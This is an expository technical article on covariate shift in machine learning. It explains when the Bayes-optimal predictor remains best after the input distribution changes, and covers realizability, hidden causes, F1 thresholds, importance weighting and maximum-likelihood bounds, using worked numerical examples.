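# Covariate shift under realizability: when the best predictor survives a change of inputs, and when it does not

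## Prediction when the inputs change: the setting and its terms

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs a predictor receives while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. "Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input, such as a patient's age or the words of an email. Authors usually cite Hidetoshi Shimodaira's 2000 paper for the term. Textbook machine learning methods assume that the cases a predictor is used on come from the same distribution as its training cases, but this assumption often fails in practice. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009) give reasons ranging from bias in experimental design to testing conditions that nobody could reproduce during training. Their standard example is a spam filter that took years to build and then receives new kinds of spam.

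If a predictor already gives the best possible answer at every input, it remains best when the mix of inputs changes. A learner whose candidate models include the true relation can often find that predictor without correcting for the change. How widely these claims apply depends on what "best" and "true" mean, and statisticians, learning theorists and Bayesians use these words differently.

### Two clinics

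Suppose that a doctor at a university clinic wants a rule for predicting pneumonia from two facts about a patient: age band and whether the patient has a fever. Those two facts are the input, x. Whether the patient has pneumonia is the outcome, y. Later a clinic beside a retirement home adopts the rule. With invented figures, the situation looks like this:

| Patient | Share of patients, university clinic | Share of patients, retirement clinic | Chance of pneumonia, either clinic |
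|---|---|---|---|
| Young, no fever | 70% | 5% | 1% |
| Young, fever | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| Old, no fever | 8% | 60% | 5% |
| Old, fever | 2% | 30% | 60% |

The university clinic's shares are the source distribution, the distribution of inputs in training. The retirement clinic's shares are the target distribution, on which the doctors use the rule. The last column is p(y|x), the probability of the outcome given the input. Multiplying a share by a chance gives the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes:

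p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

At the university clinic, for instance, 2% × 60% = 1.2% of patients are old, feverish and ill with pneumonia.

A loss function ℓ(y, z) measures how bad it is to predict z when the outcome is y. Zero-one loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Squared loss, common where y is a number, is (y − z)². Log loss applies to predictors that output probabilities, and equals minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. The risk of a rule h is its expected loss under a stated distribution:

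R(h) = Σₓ p(x) Σᵧ p(y|x) ℓ(y, h(x))

with integrals in place of sums for continuous quantities. Excess risk is the distance between a rule's risk and the lowest risk achievable under the same distribution.

Under zero-one loss, the best rule for these clinics predicts pneumonia only for old patients with a fever, because only in that group does the chance exceed one half. Its risk at the university clinic is 0.70 × 1% + 0.20 × 10% + 0.08 × 5% + 0.02 × 40% = 3.9%. The same sum with the retirement clinic's patient proportions is 15.55%. Patients of the same age group and fever status have the same chance of pneumonia at both clinics, but the best rule's risk is about four times as high at the retirement clinic because far more of its patients have a chance close to one half. A rule that never predicts pneumonia errs on 4.3% of the university clinic's patients, an excess of 0.4 percentage points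 over the best rule that a doctor might never notice. At the retirement clinic it errs on 21.55%, an excess of 6 points.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, state the learning problem in its usual form. The learner receives n independent cases from the source, each with its outcome, and sees no outcomes from the target. They measure success by excess risk under the target distribution, relative to the best member of the learner's model class. That member may be worse than the best rule of any kind, but under their log loss the two benchmarks coincide when the class contains the truth.

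### Which part of the distribution changes

The clinics differ in p(x) but agree in p(y|x) at every x, which is the definition of covariate shift. Amos Storkey, in his opening chapter of the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, gives the example of predicting lung cancer over the next five years from a person's recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people have each habit, but a person with given habits keeps the same risk. Storkey says he is ignoring confounding factors, as well as passive smoking, which would make one person's risk depend on another's habits.

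In label shift, by contrast, p(y) changes while p(x|y), the distribution of inputs given the outcome, stays fixed. Some authors call this prior probability shift or target shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, motivate it with a pneumonia outbreak, in which the disease produces the same symptoms as before but more people have it. Suppose cough is the only input, and 90% of pneumonia patients cough, compared with 10% of everyone else. If 1% of patients have pneumonia, Bayes' rule gives a coughing patient about an 8% chance of having it. If an epidemic raises the share to 20%, the chance rises to about 69%, and the best prediction for a coughing patient changes from no pneumonia to pneumonia. A doctor who knows the new p(y) can correct the prediction by substituting it for the old one in Bayes' rule. If the new p(y) is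 unknown, Lipton and colleagues estimate it from a classifier's outputs on new, undiagnosed patients, using the pattern of errors the classifier made on source data.

The relation p(y|x) can also change by itself, which is usually called concept shift. If a health authority narrows its definition of pneumonia, the patients stay the same, but the share of old, feverish patients who count as cases may fall from 60% to 30%. A rule that was best under the old definition is then wrong for that group.

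Any joint distribution can be factored as p(x)p(y|x) or as p(y)p(x|y), so we cannot tell from data collected in a single unchanging environment which factor will stay the same when the distribution changes. Storkey warns that a model of p(y|x) may perform well while the distribution is stable and fail as soon as it shifts. Causal knowledge helps here. Lipton and colleagues cite an observation by Schölkopf and co-authors that covariate shift suits predicting effects from causes, and label shift suits predicting causes from effects.

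Diagnosis from symptoms belongs to the second kind, so the two clinics are an example of covariate shift only because the doctors record age. Without age, fever is the only input, and a feverish patient's chance of pneumonia is about 15% at the university clinic and about 53% at the retirement clinic. The patients have not changed, but p(y|x) now differs between the clinics, and so does the best rule. Whether a change counts as covariate shift therefore depends on the choice of inputs as well as on the world.

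### Two predictors called "Bayes-optimal"

The Bayes predictor is the rule that picks, at each input, the answer with the lowest expected loss under the true p(y|x):

f*(x) = the z that minimises Σᵧ p(y|x) ℓ(y, z)

The Bayes predictor gives the most probable outcome under zero-one loss, the mean of y given x under squared loss, and the distribution p(y|x) itself under log loss. A different loss can give a different rule for the same world. If a missed pneumonia is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, the doctor should predict pneumonia whenever its chance exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. Every group in the table exceeds this threshold except young patients without a fever. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, call the zero-one version the Bayes optimal predictor and note that a learner cannot simply use it, because the learner does not know the distribution.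 The Bayes predictor depends only on the world and the loss, and involves no prior.

A Bayesian learner has a prior p(h) over hypotheses, and data D turn it into a posterior p(h|D). The learner's forecast is the posterior predictive, which averages the hypotheses by their posterior weight:

p(y|x, D) = Σₕ p(h|D) p(y|x, h)

In *Bayesian Learning*, a chapter of his 1997 textbook, Mitchell gives an example with three hypotheses whose posterior probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The most probable hypothesis classifies a new case as positive and the other two classify it as negative, so a vote weighted by these probabilities gives "negative" a probability of 0.6. Mitchell calls a classifier that follows the weighted vote a Bayes optimal classifier, and says that no other method with the same hypotheses and the same prior can beat it on average. Its answers over the whole range of inputs need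 not match those of any single hypothesis.

Both uses of the name are reasonable, since both predictors minimise expected loss at x by the same formula. The Bayes predictor uses the true p(y|x), while Mitchell's classifier uses the learner's own p(y|x, D). If the leading hypothesis in his example is true, the Bayes predictor predicts "positive" and the Bayes optimal classifier wrongly predicts "negative". Mitchell's claim still holds, because it concerns an average over all the hypotheses the learner still considers possible, weighted by their probability given D.

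### Three meanings of "realizable"

In classification theory, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David define realizability as the existence of a hypothesis in the learner's class with zero risk. This is a strong assumption because it requires the input to determine the outcome. In their running example of judging papayas by colour and softness, they acknowledge that two papayas alike in both may taste different. The definition also depends on the distribution. Errors at inputs of probability zero do not count, so a hypothesis can have zero risk under the source distribution and still be wrong at inputs that occur only under the target.

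Statisticians more often ask whether the model class contains the true p(y|x), including its noise. Ge and colleagues call a model well-specified if some parameter value β* gives f(y|x; β*) = p(y|x), and misspecified otherwise. Sugiyama and Kawanabe use a slightly weaker condition in *Introduction and Problem Formulation*. Their "correctly specified" model only needs to contain the true average of y at each x, whatever the distribution of the noise around it.

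For a Bayesian learner, realizability means the prior gives the truth positive weight. The preface to *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* describes the opposite case, where the prior does not contain the "true" model.

The clinic example shows how the three notions differ. Every rule based on age and fever makes some errors, so the problem is not realizable in the classification sense. A model with one free probability for each of the four groups is still well-specified, because it can represent any set of chances, including the true ones. If a Bayesian learner uses that model with a uniform prior over the four probabilities, the true combination of 1%, 10%, 5% and 60% has prior probability zero, as any single point in a continuous range does, so the problem is not realizable in the Bayesian sense either. If the prior instead spreads its weight evenly over whole percentages, the problem is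 realizable in the Bayesian sense, because the true combination has a positive prior probability of about one in 104 million.

### Three claims about covariate shift

Someone who says that covariate shift does no harm under realizability may be making any of three claims.

One claim is that the best rule, the Bayes predictor, does not change when p(x) changes, because its formula contains p(y|x) and the loss but not p(x). This claim does not depend on a learner, data or a model class, so it holds for the clinics whether or not any doctor discovers the rule.

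Another is that a learner can find the best rule from source data alone, without reweighting the cases to resemble the target. This depends on both the model class and the source data. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, shows that when the model class contains the true p(y|x), the true parameter has the lowest log-loss risk under both source and target. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) treats it as known that, in this case, ordinary maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter that makes the observed outcomes most probable, leads to the optimal model. Ge and colleagues prove a version for finite samples and a broad family of parametric models, and show that no other method improves on maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. If the university clinic had never treated an old patient, the best rule for old patients would be the same,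 but the four-group model could not have learned it from the clinic's records.

A Bayesian forecast is optimal as judged by the learner's own prior. Lars Kai Hansen, in his chapter of the volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, writes that averaging over the posterior is optimal if the prior is correct. "Optimal" here means best on average over possible worlds drawn from that prior, but the learner has to predict in only one of them. A doctor who has seen few old patients and starts out almost certain that fever in the old is harmless can make the best forecasts available given that belief and still misdiagnose most of the feverish patients at the retirement clinic.

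## Why one prediction rule is best under every input distribution

The proof that the Bayes predictor stays best when the mix of inputs changes is short, and it needs no data, prior or learner. Let L(x, z) be the expected loss of predicting z at input x:

L(x, z) = Σᵧ p(y|x) ℓ(y, z)

The risk of a rule h under an input distribution q is the average of these losses over the inputs:

R(h, q) = Σₓ q(x) L(x, h(x))

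At each input, the Bayes predictor f* picks the z with the lowest L(x, z). No rule h can therefore do better at any single input, which means that L(x, f*(x)) ≤ L(x, h(x)) for every x. The weights q(x) are never negative, so multiplying both sides by q(x) and adding over the inputs preserves the inequality:

R(f*, q) ≤ R(h, q)

This holds for any q, so f* has the lowest risk under the source, the target and every other input distribution. Conversely, a rule that is best under every q must have the lowest expected loss at every input, because q may put all its weight on one input.

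Subtracting the two risks gives the excess risk of any other rule:

R(h, q) − R(f*, q) = Σₓ q(x) [L(x, h(x)) − L(x, f*(x))]

The term in brackets is the expected loss of h's prediction at x minus that of the best prediction there. Changing q changes the weight on each of these differences but cannot make any of them negative. Tian points out that under log loss, the difference equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true p(y|x) and the predicted distribution, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two agree.

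The proof assumes three things. The relation p(y|x) must be the same under both distributions, because otherwise L(x, z) changes. The rule must be free to give any answer at each input, regardless of its answers at other inputs. And the measure of success must be an average of the losses on individual inputs.

### The best rule stays the same but its error rate changes

Suppose there are two inputs, a and b. The chance that y = 1 is 0.9 at a and 0.3 at b, and the loss is zero-one. The best rule predicts 1 at a and 0 at b, with an error rate of 0.1 at a and 0.3 at b. Only four rules are possible without randomising:

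| Prediction at a | Prediction at b | Error rate, 80% a and 20% b | Error rate, 20% a and 80% b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

The top rule has the lowest error rate under both mixes, although that rate nearly doubles, from 14% to 26%. If a hospital retrained its model because of this rise, it could not find a better rule using the same inputs. The two middle rows swap ranks, so if the model class allowed only constant predictions, the best one would depend on the mix.

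Scott (2019), in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation*, calls a criterion of success "immune" to a class of changes if the same rule is optimal before and after them, even if its risk rises. Earlier theorists had bounded the target risk by the source risk plus a measure of how far apart the two distributions are, and had concluded that source and target must be similar. Scott shows that optimal prediction is possible even when they are very different. He says the results seem to conflict partly because he compares a rule with the best possible one, while some of the earlier work required a low absolute risk.

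A fixed p(y|x) also limits how bad the worst case can be. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020) consider every target population that could be a sufficiently large subgroup of the training population. If the training population is 80% a and 20% b, the best rule is wrong on 14% of it. An adversary who may choose the subgroup by both input and outcome can select exactly those cases, which makes the error rate 100%. An adversary who may choose only by input can raise the error rate to at most 30%, by selecting only b. The Bayes predictor has the lowest risk in each subgroup chosen by input, so it is best both on average and in the worst case.

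*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) notes that the best classifier remains optimal under covariate shift, while a learned approximation to it "might be arbitrarily bad". Suppose one source case in a thousand is a b, and a learned classifier wrongly predicts 1 for every b. The mistake adds 0.04 percentage points to its error rate on the source, but 40 points on a target made up entirely of b's.

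### Inputs that have probability zero in the source

The source distribution determines the Bayes predictor only on inputs that can occur in it. At an input with p(x) = 0, the formula p(y|x) = p(x, y)/p(x) gives zero divided by zero. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) uses the general definition from measure theory, which also covers continuous inputs. A function of the inputs counts as the conditional probability of y = 1 if integrating it over any set of inputs, with respect to the input distribution, gives the probability that a case falls in that set and has y = 1. Changing the function on a set of probability zero leaves these integrals the same, so many functions satisfy the definition.

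The source distribution can fail to determine the best rule for the target when the target gives positive probability to a set of inputs that has probability zero under the source. Every exact value of a continuous input such as blood pressure has probability zero, but that alone causes no problem. Suppose the example had another input c, absent from the source but making up 10% of the target, where the chance of y = 1 is 0.8. Two rules that differ only at c have the same source risk, but the one that predicts 0 there has a target error rate 6 percentage points higher than the one that predicts 1. There may well be a definite fact about how c leads to y, but the source distribution does not determine it.

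The same gap affects attempts to measure how much p(y|x) has changed. A standard bound on target error includes the average difference between the source and target chances of y = 1. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the source chance is arbitrary wherever only the target has inputs, so the average difference over target inputs has no definite value.

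### Hidden causes

Even where the inputs overlap fully, p(y|x) may change because of a variable that nobody recorded. Let z be a hidden cause that is either present (1) or absent (0). The chance of y = 1 at an input x is then an average over z:

P(y=1|x) = P(z=1|x) P(y=1|x, z=1) + P(z=0|x) P(y=1|x, z=0)

Suppose the chance of y = 1 at this x is 0.9 when z is present and 0.2 when it is absent, in both populations. If z is present in 80% of the source cases with this x, then P(y=1|x) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, and the best prediction is 1. If z is present in only 10% of the target cases with this x, then P(y=1|x) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27, and the best prediction is 0. Someone who keeps predicting 1 for these target cases is wrong 73% of the time. The best prediction changes from 1 to 0 when the share of cases with z drops below 3/7, or about 43%.

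Srivastava and colleagues describe a model trained on the general population to predict heart disease from obesity. It may do badly at a rehabilitation centre full of recent smokers, who are often underweight and have a high risk of heart disease. The relation between obesity, smoking and heart disease is the same in both places, but the relation between obesity and heart disease differs when smoking is left out. For this reason, they consider the covariate shift assumption "usually violated". They ask crowdworkers why a training case with these features might have this label, treat the answers as stand-ins for the missing variable, and train a model to keep its worst-case loss low when the distribution of answers changes. This improved results by 5–10% on recognising rotated digits and by 1.5–5% on New York police stops from different locations. The deployed model still receives only x,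 so the method limits the damage from a hidden cause but does not find the best rule for each new population.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) considers a hidden variable whose distribution differs between environments, and the type of shift depends on where that variable sits in the causal structure. If it affects y only through x, the result is covariate shift. If it affects x only through y, the result is label shift. If it affects both directly, p(x), p(y), p(y|x) and p(x|y) can all change at once. In a simulation of this last case, y rose with x within every environment, but a linear regression on the pooled data found that y fell as x rose (an instance of Simpson's paradox). Adding summary statistics of each environment's inputs recovered the right direction, and adding an input that carried information about the hidden variable improved the predictions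 further. The simulation used environments chosen to barely overlap, so it shows that such a reversal can happen but doesn't indicate how often it does.

Some evidence suggests that the problem is common in practice. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe changes in p(y|x) as common in tabular data, where each case is a row of recorded facts, and attribute them to missing variables. They compared 22 algorithms on 7,650 pairs of source and target populations. Writing each row as text and encoding it with a language model, to bring in outside knowledge, gave inconsistent gains by itself. The resulting models adapted well once they had outcomes from the target population, even as few as 32.

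Discarding inputs can create the same problem as failing to record them, as happened with the two clinics when age was left out. Tasche therefore calls covariate shift "fragile". He considers all target distributions that give probability zero to every event that has probability zero under the source. He proves that a reduced set of inputs preserves covariate shift for all of these targets only if it is sufficient, meaning that it predicts the outcome as well as the full set does under the source. In one of his examples, splitting a single continuous input into "high" and "low" destroys covariate shift wherever he puts the cut. Label shift survives such simplifications, because if the distribution of the full inputs given y stays the same, so does the distribution given y of anything computed from them.

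### How much of p(y|x) must stay fixed

A fixed p(y|x) is sufficient for the proof, but for some losses a weaker condition is enough. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (Ruan, Dubois and Maddison, 2022) defines "generalized covariate shift" as the condition that a single rule gives the best prediction in every environment, at every input that occurs there. For log loss, this requires all of p(y|x) to stay fixed. For squared loss, only the mean of y at each input has to stay fixed, and for zero-one loss, only the most probable outcome.

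If the chance of y = 1 at input a falls from 0.9 to 0.6, for instance, 1 is still the best prediction under zero-one loss, although it is wrong four times as often. Under squared loss, the old prediction of 0.9 is no longer best, and keeping it adds (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09 to the expected loss per case. A doctor who needs only a yes or no can therefore tolerate some changes that would make reported probabilities wrong. *Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift* (2025) describes a line of work on yes-or-no classification that assumes the probabilities differ between source and target but the best decision at each input stays the same.

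### Scores that tie inputs together

Some popular scores are not averages over separate inputs. F1, a common score when positive cases are rare, combines precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, with recall, the share of actual positives that the rule finds. If TP, FP and FN are the shares of cases that are true positives, false positives and false negatives, then:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

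The denominator of F1 equals the share of cases the rule predicts to be positive plus the share that are positive. Take an input that makes up a share m of the population and has chance η of a positive outcome. Changing the prediction there from 0 to 1 adds 2mη to the numerator and m to the denominator, which raises F1 exactly when 2η is greater than the current F1. The best rule therefore predicts 1 wherever the chance of a positive is at least half the highest achievable F1, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. That maximum depends on the whole population, so the best prediction at one input depends on how common the others are.

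The two-input example shows the effect:

| Rule | F1, 80% a and 20% b | F1, 20% a and 80% b |
|---|---|---|
| Predict 1 only at a | 0.911 | 0.581 |
| Predict 1 at both | 0.876 | 0.592 |

Under the first mix, the cut-off is half of 0.911, or about 0.46. The chance at b is 0.3, which is below the cut-off, so the best prediction there is 0. Under the second mix, the cut-off is half of 0.592, or just under 0.30, so the same chance is now above it and the best prediction is 1. The best prediction at b changes even though p(y|x) is the same under both mixes.

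The effect can be much larger. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy show that if a classifier has no information and gives every case the same probability, predicting that every case is positive maximises expected F1, however rare positives are. They studied the assignment of 26,853 subject terms to biomedical articles, averaging the F1 scores of the individual terms. If the features that predict a rare term are lost, maximising this average leads to assigning the term very often.

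The term "Bayes-optimal" can hide this dependence. *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019) uses it for the rule that maximises the F-score, the family of scores that includes F1, while stressing that the rule's cut-off depends on the distribution. Such a rule may stop being optimal under covariate shift. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that any score that ranks inputs in the same order as P(y=1|x) gives an optimal rule once it has the right cut-off. Covariate shift leaves that order unchanged, so only the cut-off needs to change.

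### When the probabilities drift but their order holds

Scott builds on the fact that a ranking can survive when the probabilities do not. In what he calls covariate shift with posterior drift, p(x) may change freely, and p(y|x) may change as long as the order of the inputs stays the same. Formally, there is a strictly increasing function φ such that, at every x:

P_source(y=1|x) = φ(P_target(y=1|x))

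*Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) gives a medical example in which a patient who is more likely than another to have a disease in the source population is also more likely to have it in the target population.

Ordinary covariate shift is the case where φ changes nothing. Label shift also preserves the order. In the pneumonia epidemic described earlier, the disease becomes more likely in patients with and without a cough, but it is still more likely in those who cough. For two outcomes, *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) shows that the order also holds under any change that multiplies the joint distribution by one factor depending on x and another depending on y.

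The rule with the lowest error rate may not remain best under posterior drift. If the chances at a and b rise from 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.95 and 0.6, their order stays the same but the best prediction at b changes. Scott proves a positive result for a different criterion, the controlled discovery rate, where the aim is to find as many true positives as possible while predicting "positive" for at most a fixed share of the target cases. This suits a clinic that can afford follow-up tests for only some of its patients. The best policy is to rank patients by their chance of disease and go down the list until the quota is full. Source data give the ranking, and target inputs without outcomes give the cutoff.

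Such a quota makes the best decision for one input depend on how common the others are, much as F1 does. If a clinic can test half its patients and the mix is 80% a and 20% b, all the tests go to a. If the mix is 20% a and 80% b, every a gets a test and so do 37.5% of the b. Scott's immunity result therefore assumes that the learner has a sample of target inputs. Given that sample, the source probabilities lead to the same rule as the target probabilities would. The source must also cover every input in the target, and his estimation results also require a cut-off that fills the quota exactly, without large clusters of cases around it.

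Scott also collects results for other measures and other changes, including label noise, where the training outcomes are partly wrong. Together with the proof at the start of this section, they give the following picture:

| Measure | Aim | Changes that leave the best rule the same |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Fewest mistakes | Covariate shift; noise that flips both outcomes at the same rate, below one half |
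| Balanced error rate | Lowest average of the error rates among positives and among negatives | Label shift; noise whose rate depends only on the true outcome |
| Neyman–Pearson criterion | Most positives found, with a cap on the share of negatives flagged | Label shift; noise that corrupts only true negatives, at a constant rate |
| Area under the ROC curve | Ranking positives above negatives | A form of annotator noise that preserves the order of the inputs |
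| Controlled discovery rate | Most positives found within a quota | Covariate shift with posterior drift, given the target inputs |

If annotators flip 20% of outcomes at random, for example, the recorded chance of y = 1 falls from 0.9 to 0.74 at a and rises from 0.3 to 0.38 at b. Both stay on the same side of one half, so the predictions that minimize the error rate do not change. The best rule for the balanced error rate, however, can change under covariate shift, because it predicts 1 wherever P(y=1|x) exceeds the overall share of positives, and that share depends on the mix of inputs.

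Posterior drift does not cover every change in a hidden cause. In the earlier example, the chance of y = 1 at x fell from 0.76 to 0.27 when the hidden cause became rarer. If the chance at another input stays at 0.5, the two inputs swap places in the ranking, and a clinic that fills its quota by the old ranking will test the wrong patients first.

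## Model classes that contain the truth and model classes that do not

The proof that one rule is best under every input distribution assumes that a rule's answer at each input can be chosen independently of its answers elsewhere. Most models don't allow this. A straight line has only a slope and an intercept to adjust, so a change that improves its prediction at one input also moves its predictions at others. If the true relation is a line, this does no harm, because the same line is right at every input. Otherwise, the best line accepts more error at some inputs to reduce error at others, and the input distribution determines which errors count most.

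Suppose that y = x² exactly, and that a learner fits a line by minimising the mean squared error. The slope of the best line is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. If the inputs are uniform on [0, 1], the covariance and variance are both 1/12, so the slope is 1 and the intercept is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. If the inputs are uniform on [1, 2], the variance is the same but the covariance is 1/4, so the slope is 3 and the intercept is −13/6.

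| Line | Mean squared error on [0, 1] | Mean squared error on [1, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| y = x − 1/6 | 0.0056 | 1.339 |
| y = 3x − 13/6 | 1.339 | 0.0056 |

Each line is the best on its own interval, but on the other interval its error is 241 times that of the best line there. At x = 2 the first line predicts 1.83, while y is 4. More data from [0, 1] would not help, because the first line is already the fit to unlimited data from that interval. The Bayes predictor is the parabola on both intervals, and no line can match it. If the learner adds an x² term to the model, any three distinct points from [0, 1] determine the parabola, and the shift does no harm. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) treats covariate shift as a serious problem only when the regression model is misspecified.

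### Weighting the training cases

Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training case by the density ratio:

w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x)

where p_S and p_T are the source and target distributions of the inputs. Because p_S(x) w(x) = p_T(x), the weighted risk under the source equals the ordinary risk under the target:

Σₓ p_S(x) w(x) L(x, h(x)) = Σₓ p_T(x) L(x, h(x))

With enough data, a learner that minimises the weighted loss therefore finds the best member of its class for the target. This works only if the source includes the inputs that matter in the target, since no weighting can turn data from [0, 1] into data from [1, 2].

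Suppose instead that 90% of source inputs come from [0, 1] and 10% from [1, 2], evenly spread within each interval, and that the target reverses these shares. The weights are 1/9 on the first interval and 9 on the second. Among 1,000 source cases, the 100 or so from [1, 2] carry about 90% of the total weight, so noise in those outcomes has a large effect on the fit.

A learner can compromise by raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1. The table shows how this affects the line's error on the target with unlimited data. The last column is for a separate problem that needs no correction because y has the same mean at every input. In that problem, the learner estimates the mean by a weighted average.

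| Power | Weight on [0, 1] | Weight on [1, 2] | Target error of the fitted line | Variance of the weighted average, relative to no weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting) | 1 | 1 | 0.260 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 3 | 0.089 | 2.8 |
| 1 (full weighting) | 1/9 | 9 | 0.063 | 8.1 |

The best line for this target has an error of 0.063, so full weighting removes all of the avoidable error. But full weighting also makes the variance eight times as large on the problem that needed no correction. Using the square root of the weights instead removes 87% of the avoidable error, with about a third of that variance.

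In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), Shimodaira compared estimators that maximise a weighted log-likelihood by their expected Kullback–Leibler loss in the target population. If the model is misspecified, the best weight function for very large samples is the density ratio, whereas a well-specified model is best fitted with equal weights, which is ordinary maximum likelihood. For moderate samples the best weights lie between these two, and he proposed choosing them with an information criterion that estimates the expected loss from the data.

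Ordinary cross-validation would be a poor way to choose the power, because it estimates error on the source, where the unweighted line is the best of the three in the table. In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) fit least-squares models with a range of powers from 0 to 1 and average them in proportions computed from the data, rather than picking a single power. They prove that, under misspecification, this average becomes as good in large samples as the best possible average of those models.

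In practice the learner must also estimate the density ratio. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) cites evidence that the correction can have a high variance and depend heavily on the estimation method, even when the shift looks minor. Inputs irrelevant to the outcome make this worse. Suppose each case in the example also has an irrelevant yes-or-no feature, which is "yes" for half of the source and three quarters of the target, independently of x. The full density ratio then gains a factor of 1.5 or 0.5, which raises the mean squared weight from 8.1 to 10.1 with no benefit. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) analyses a remedy in which the learner computes the weights from a summary of the inputs that keeps what matters for prediction. It proves that, under certain conditions and with a large enough sample, this gives a lower expected target risk than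 weighting on the original inputs, even if the model is misspecified.

### The cost of a shift when the model is well-specified

Shimodaira compared maximum likelihood only with other weighted versions of itself, and only in the limit of large samples. Ge and colleagues removed both restrictions. Their central quantity is:

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

Here n is the number of source cases, and Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. I_S and I_T are Fisher information matrices, which give the expected curvature of the log loss at the true parameters β*, averaged over source inputs for I_S and target inputs for I_T. Where the curvature is high, a small error in a parameter makes the predictions much worse, so the parameter can be estimated precisely from data there.

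A short approximation shows where the formula comes from. Near β*, the excess log loss on the target is about:

½ (β − β*)ᵀ I_T (β − β*)

For large n, the errors in the maximum likelihood estimate have a covariance of about I_S⁻¹/n. Averaging the excess loss over these errors gives Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(2n). The source determines the size of the parameter errors through I_S, and the target determines how much those errors increase the loss through I_T. Without a shift, the two matrices cancel and the trace is d, the number of parameters.

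Ge and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the excess risk of maximum likelihood on the target is at most a constant times Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) log(d/δ)/n. This requires a sample above a certain threshold and three further conditions:

- The gradient and curvature of the loss on the sample must stay close to their expected values.
- The third derivatives of the loss must be bounded.
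- The loss on the sample must have a single minimum.

The density ratio does not need to be bounded. The lower bound applies to every method. Any small region of parameter values contains some true parameter for which the method's expected excess risk is at least Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(50n) when n is large enough. This bound requires that the Fisher information change smoothly within the region, that the excess risk be convex, and that both matrices be positive definite, so that the source carries some information about every parameter. The upper and lower bounds depend on the shift and on n in the same way.

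Linear regression shows the size of the effect. Suppose there are d inputs, and that in the source they are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. In the target they have mean vector α and variance σ², and the noise in y has variance 1. The matrix I_S is then the identity, I_T is ααᵀ + σ²I, and the trace is:

‖α‖² + σ²d

With d = 10 and σ = 1, the trace is 10 if the mean does not move. If the mean moves so that ‖α‖² = 90, the trace is 100, and the learner needs about ten times as many source cases to reach the same excess risk, because errors in the coefficients matter more when the target inputs are further from zero. The threshold that n must pass also rises from 40 to about 1,020, leaving out a constant and a logarithm. A shift can also help. If the mean stays at zero and σ² falls to 0.25, the trace is 2.5.

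Weighting would fail here because almost any real sample would miss the few inputs that carry nearly all the weight. For two normal distributions that differ only in their means, the mean squared weight is exp(‖α‖²), which is about 10³⁹ when ‖α‖² = 90. Maximum likelihood needs only ten times the data because the linear form of the relation lets it extrapolate from common inputs to distant ones.

The same calculation applies to the parabola. If a learner fits a quadratic to noisy data from [0, 1] and uses it on [1, 2], the trace is 255, compared with 3 if the inputs stay on [0, 1]. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the expected excess squared error on [1, 2] is about 255 × 0.01/n. This falls below 0.0056, the error of the best line for [1, 2], after about 460 cases. The error on [1, 2] of a line fitted to data from [0, 1] stays near 1.339 however many cases the learner collects.

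Shifts in irrelevant directions also increase the error of maximum likelihood. In a logistic regression example, Ge and colleagues move the inputs a distance r in a direction that has no effect on the outcome. The trace still rises to roughly d + r², because the learner has to estimate that direction's effect and the estimate is never exactly zero. Someone who knew in advance that the direction was irrelevant could do better. This is consistent with the lower bound, which concerns the worst case over all parameter values near a given point.

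### The bounds when the model is misspecified

Ge and colleagues show that when the model is misspecified, maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong parameters, as the fitted line does in the first example, while the weighted version converges to the best parameters for the target. The weighted version's excess risk is at most a constant times Tr(G_w H_w⁻¹) log(d/δ)/n. Here H_w is the average curvature of the loss on the target, and G_w is the average over the source of w(x)² times the outer product of the loss gradient with itself. Because the weights are squared, the proof has to assume that the density ratio is bounded.

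They also prove that the weighted trace is never smaller than the unweighted one when the model is well-specified. For the weighted average in the earlier table, with noise of variance 1, the weighted trace is 8.1 and the unweighted trace is 1. Weighting a correct model therefore reduces accuracy without any benefit in return.

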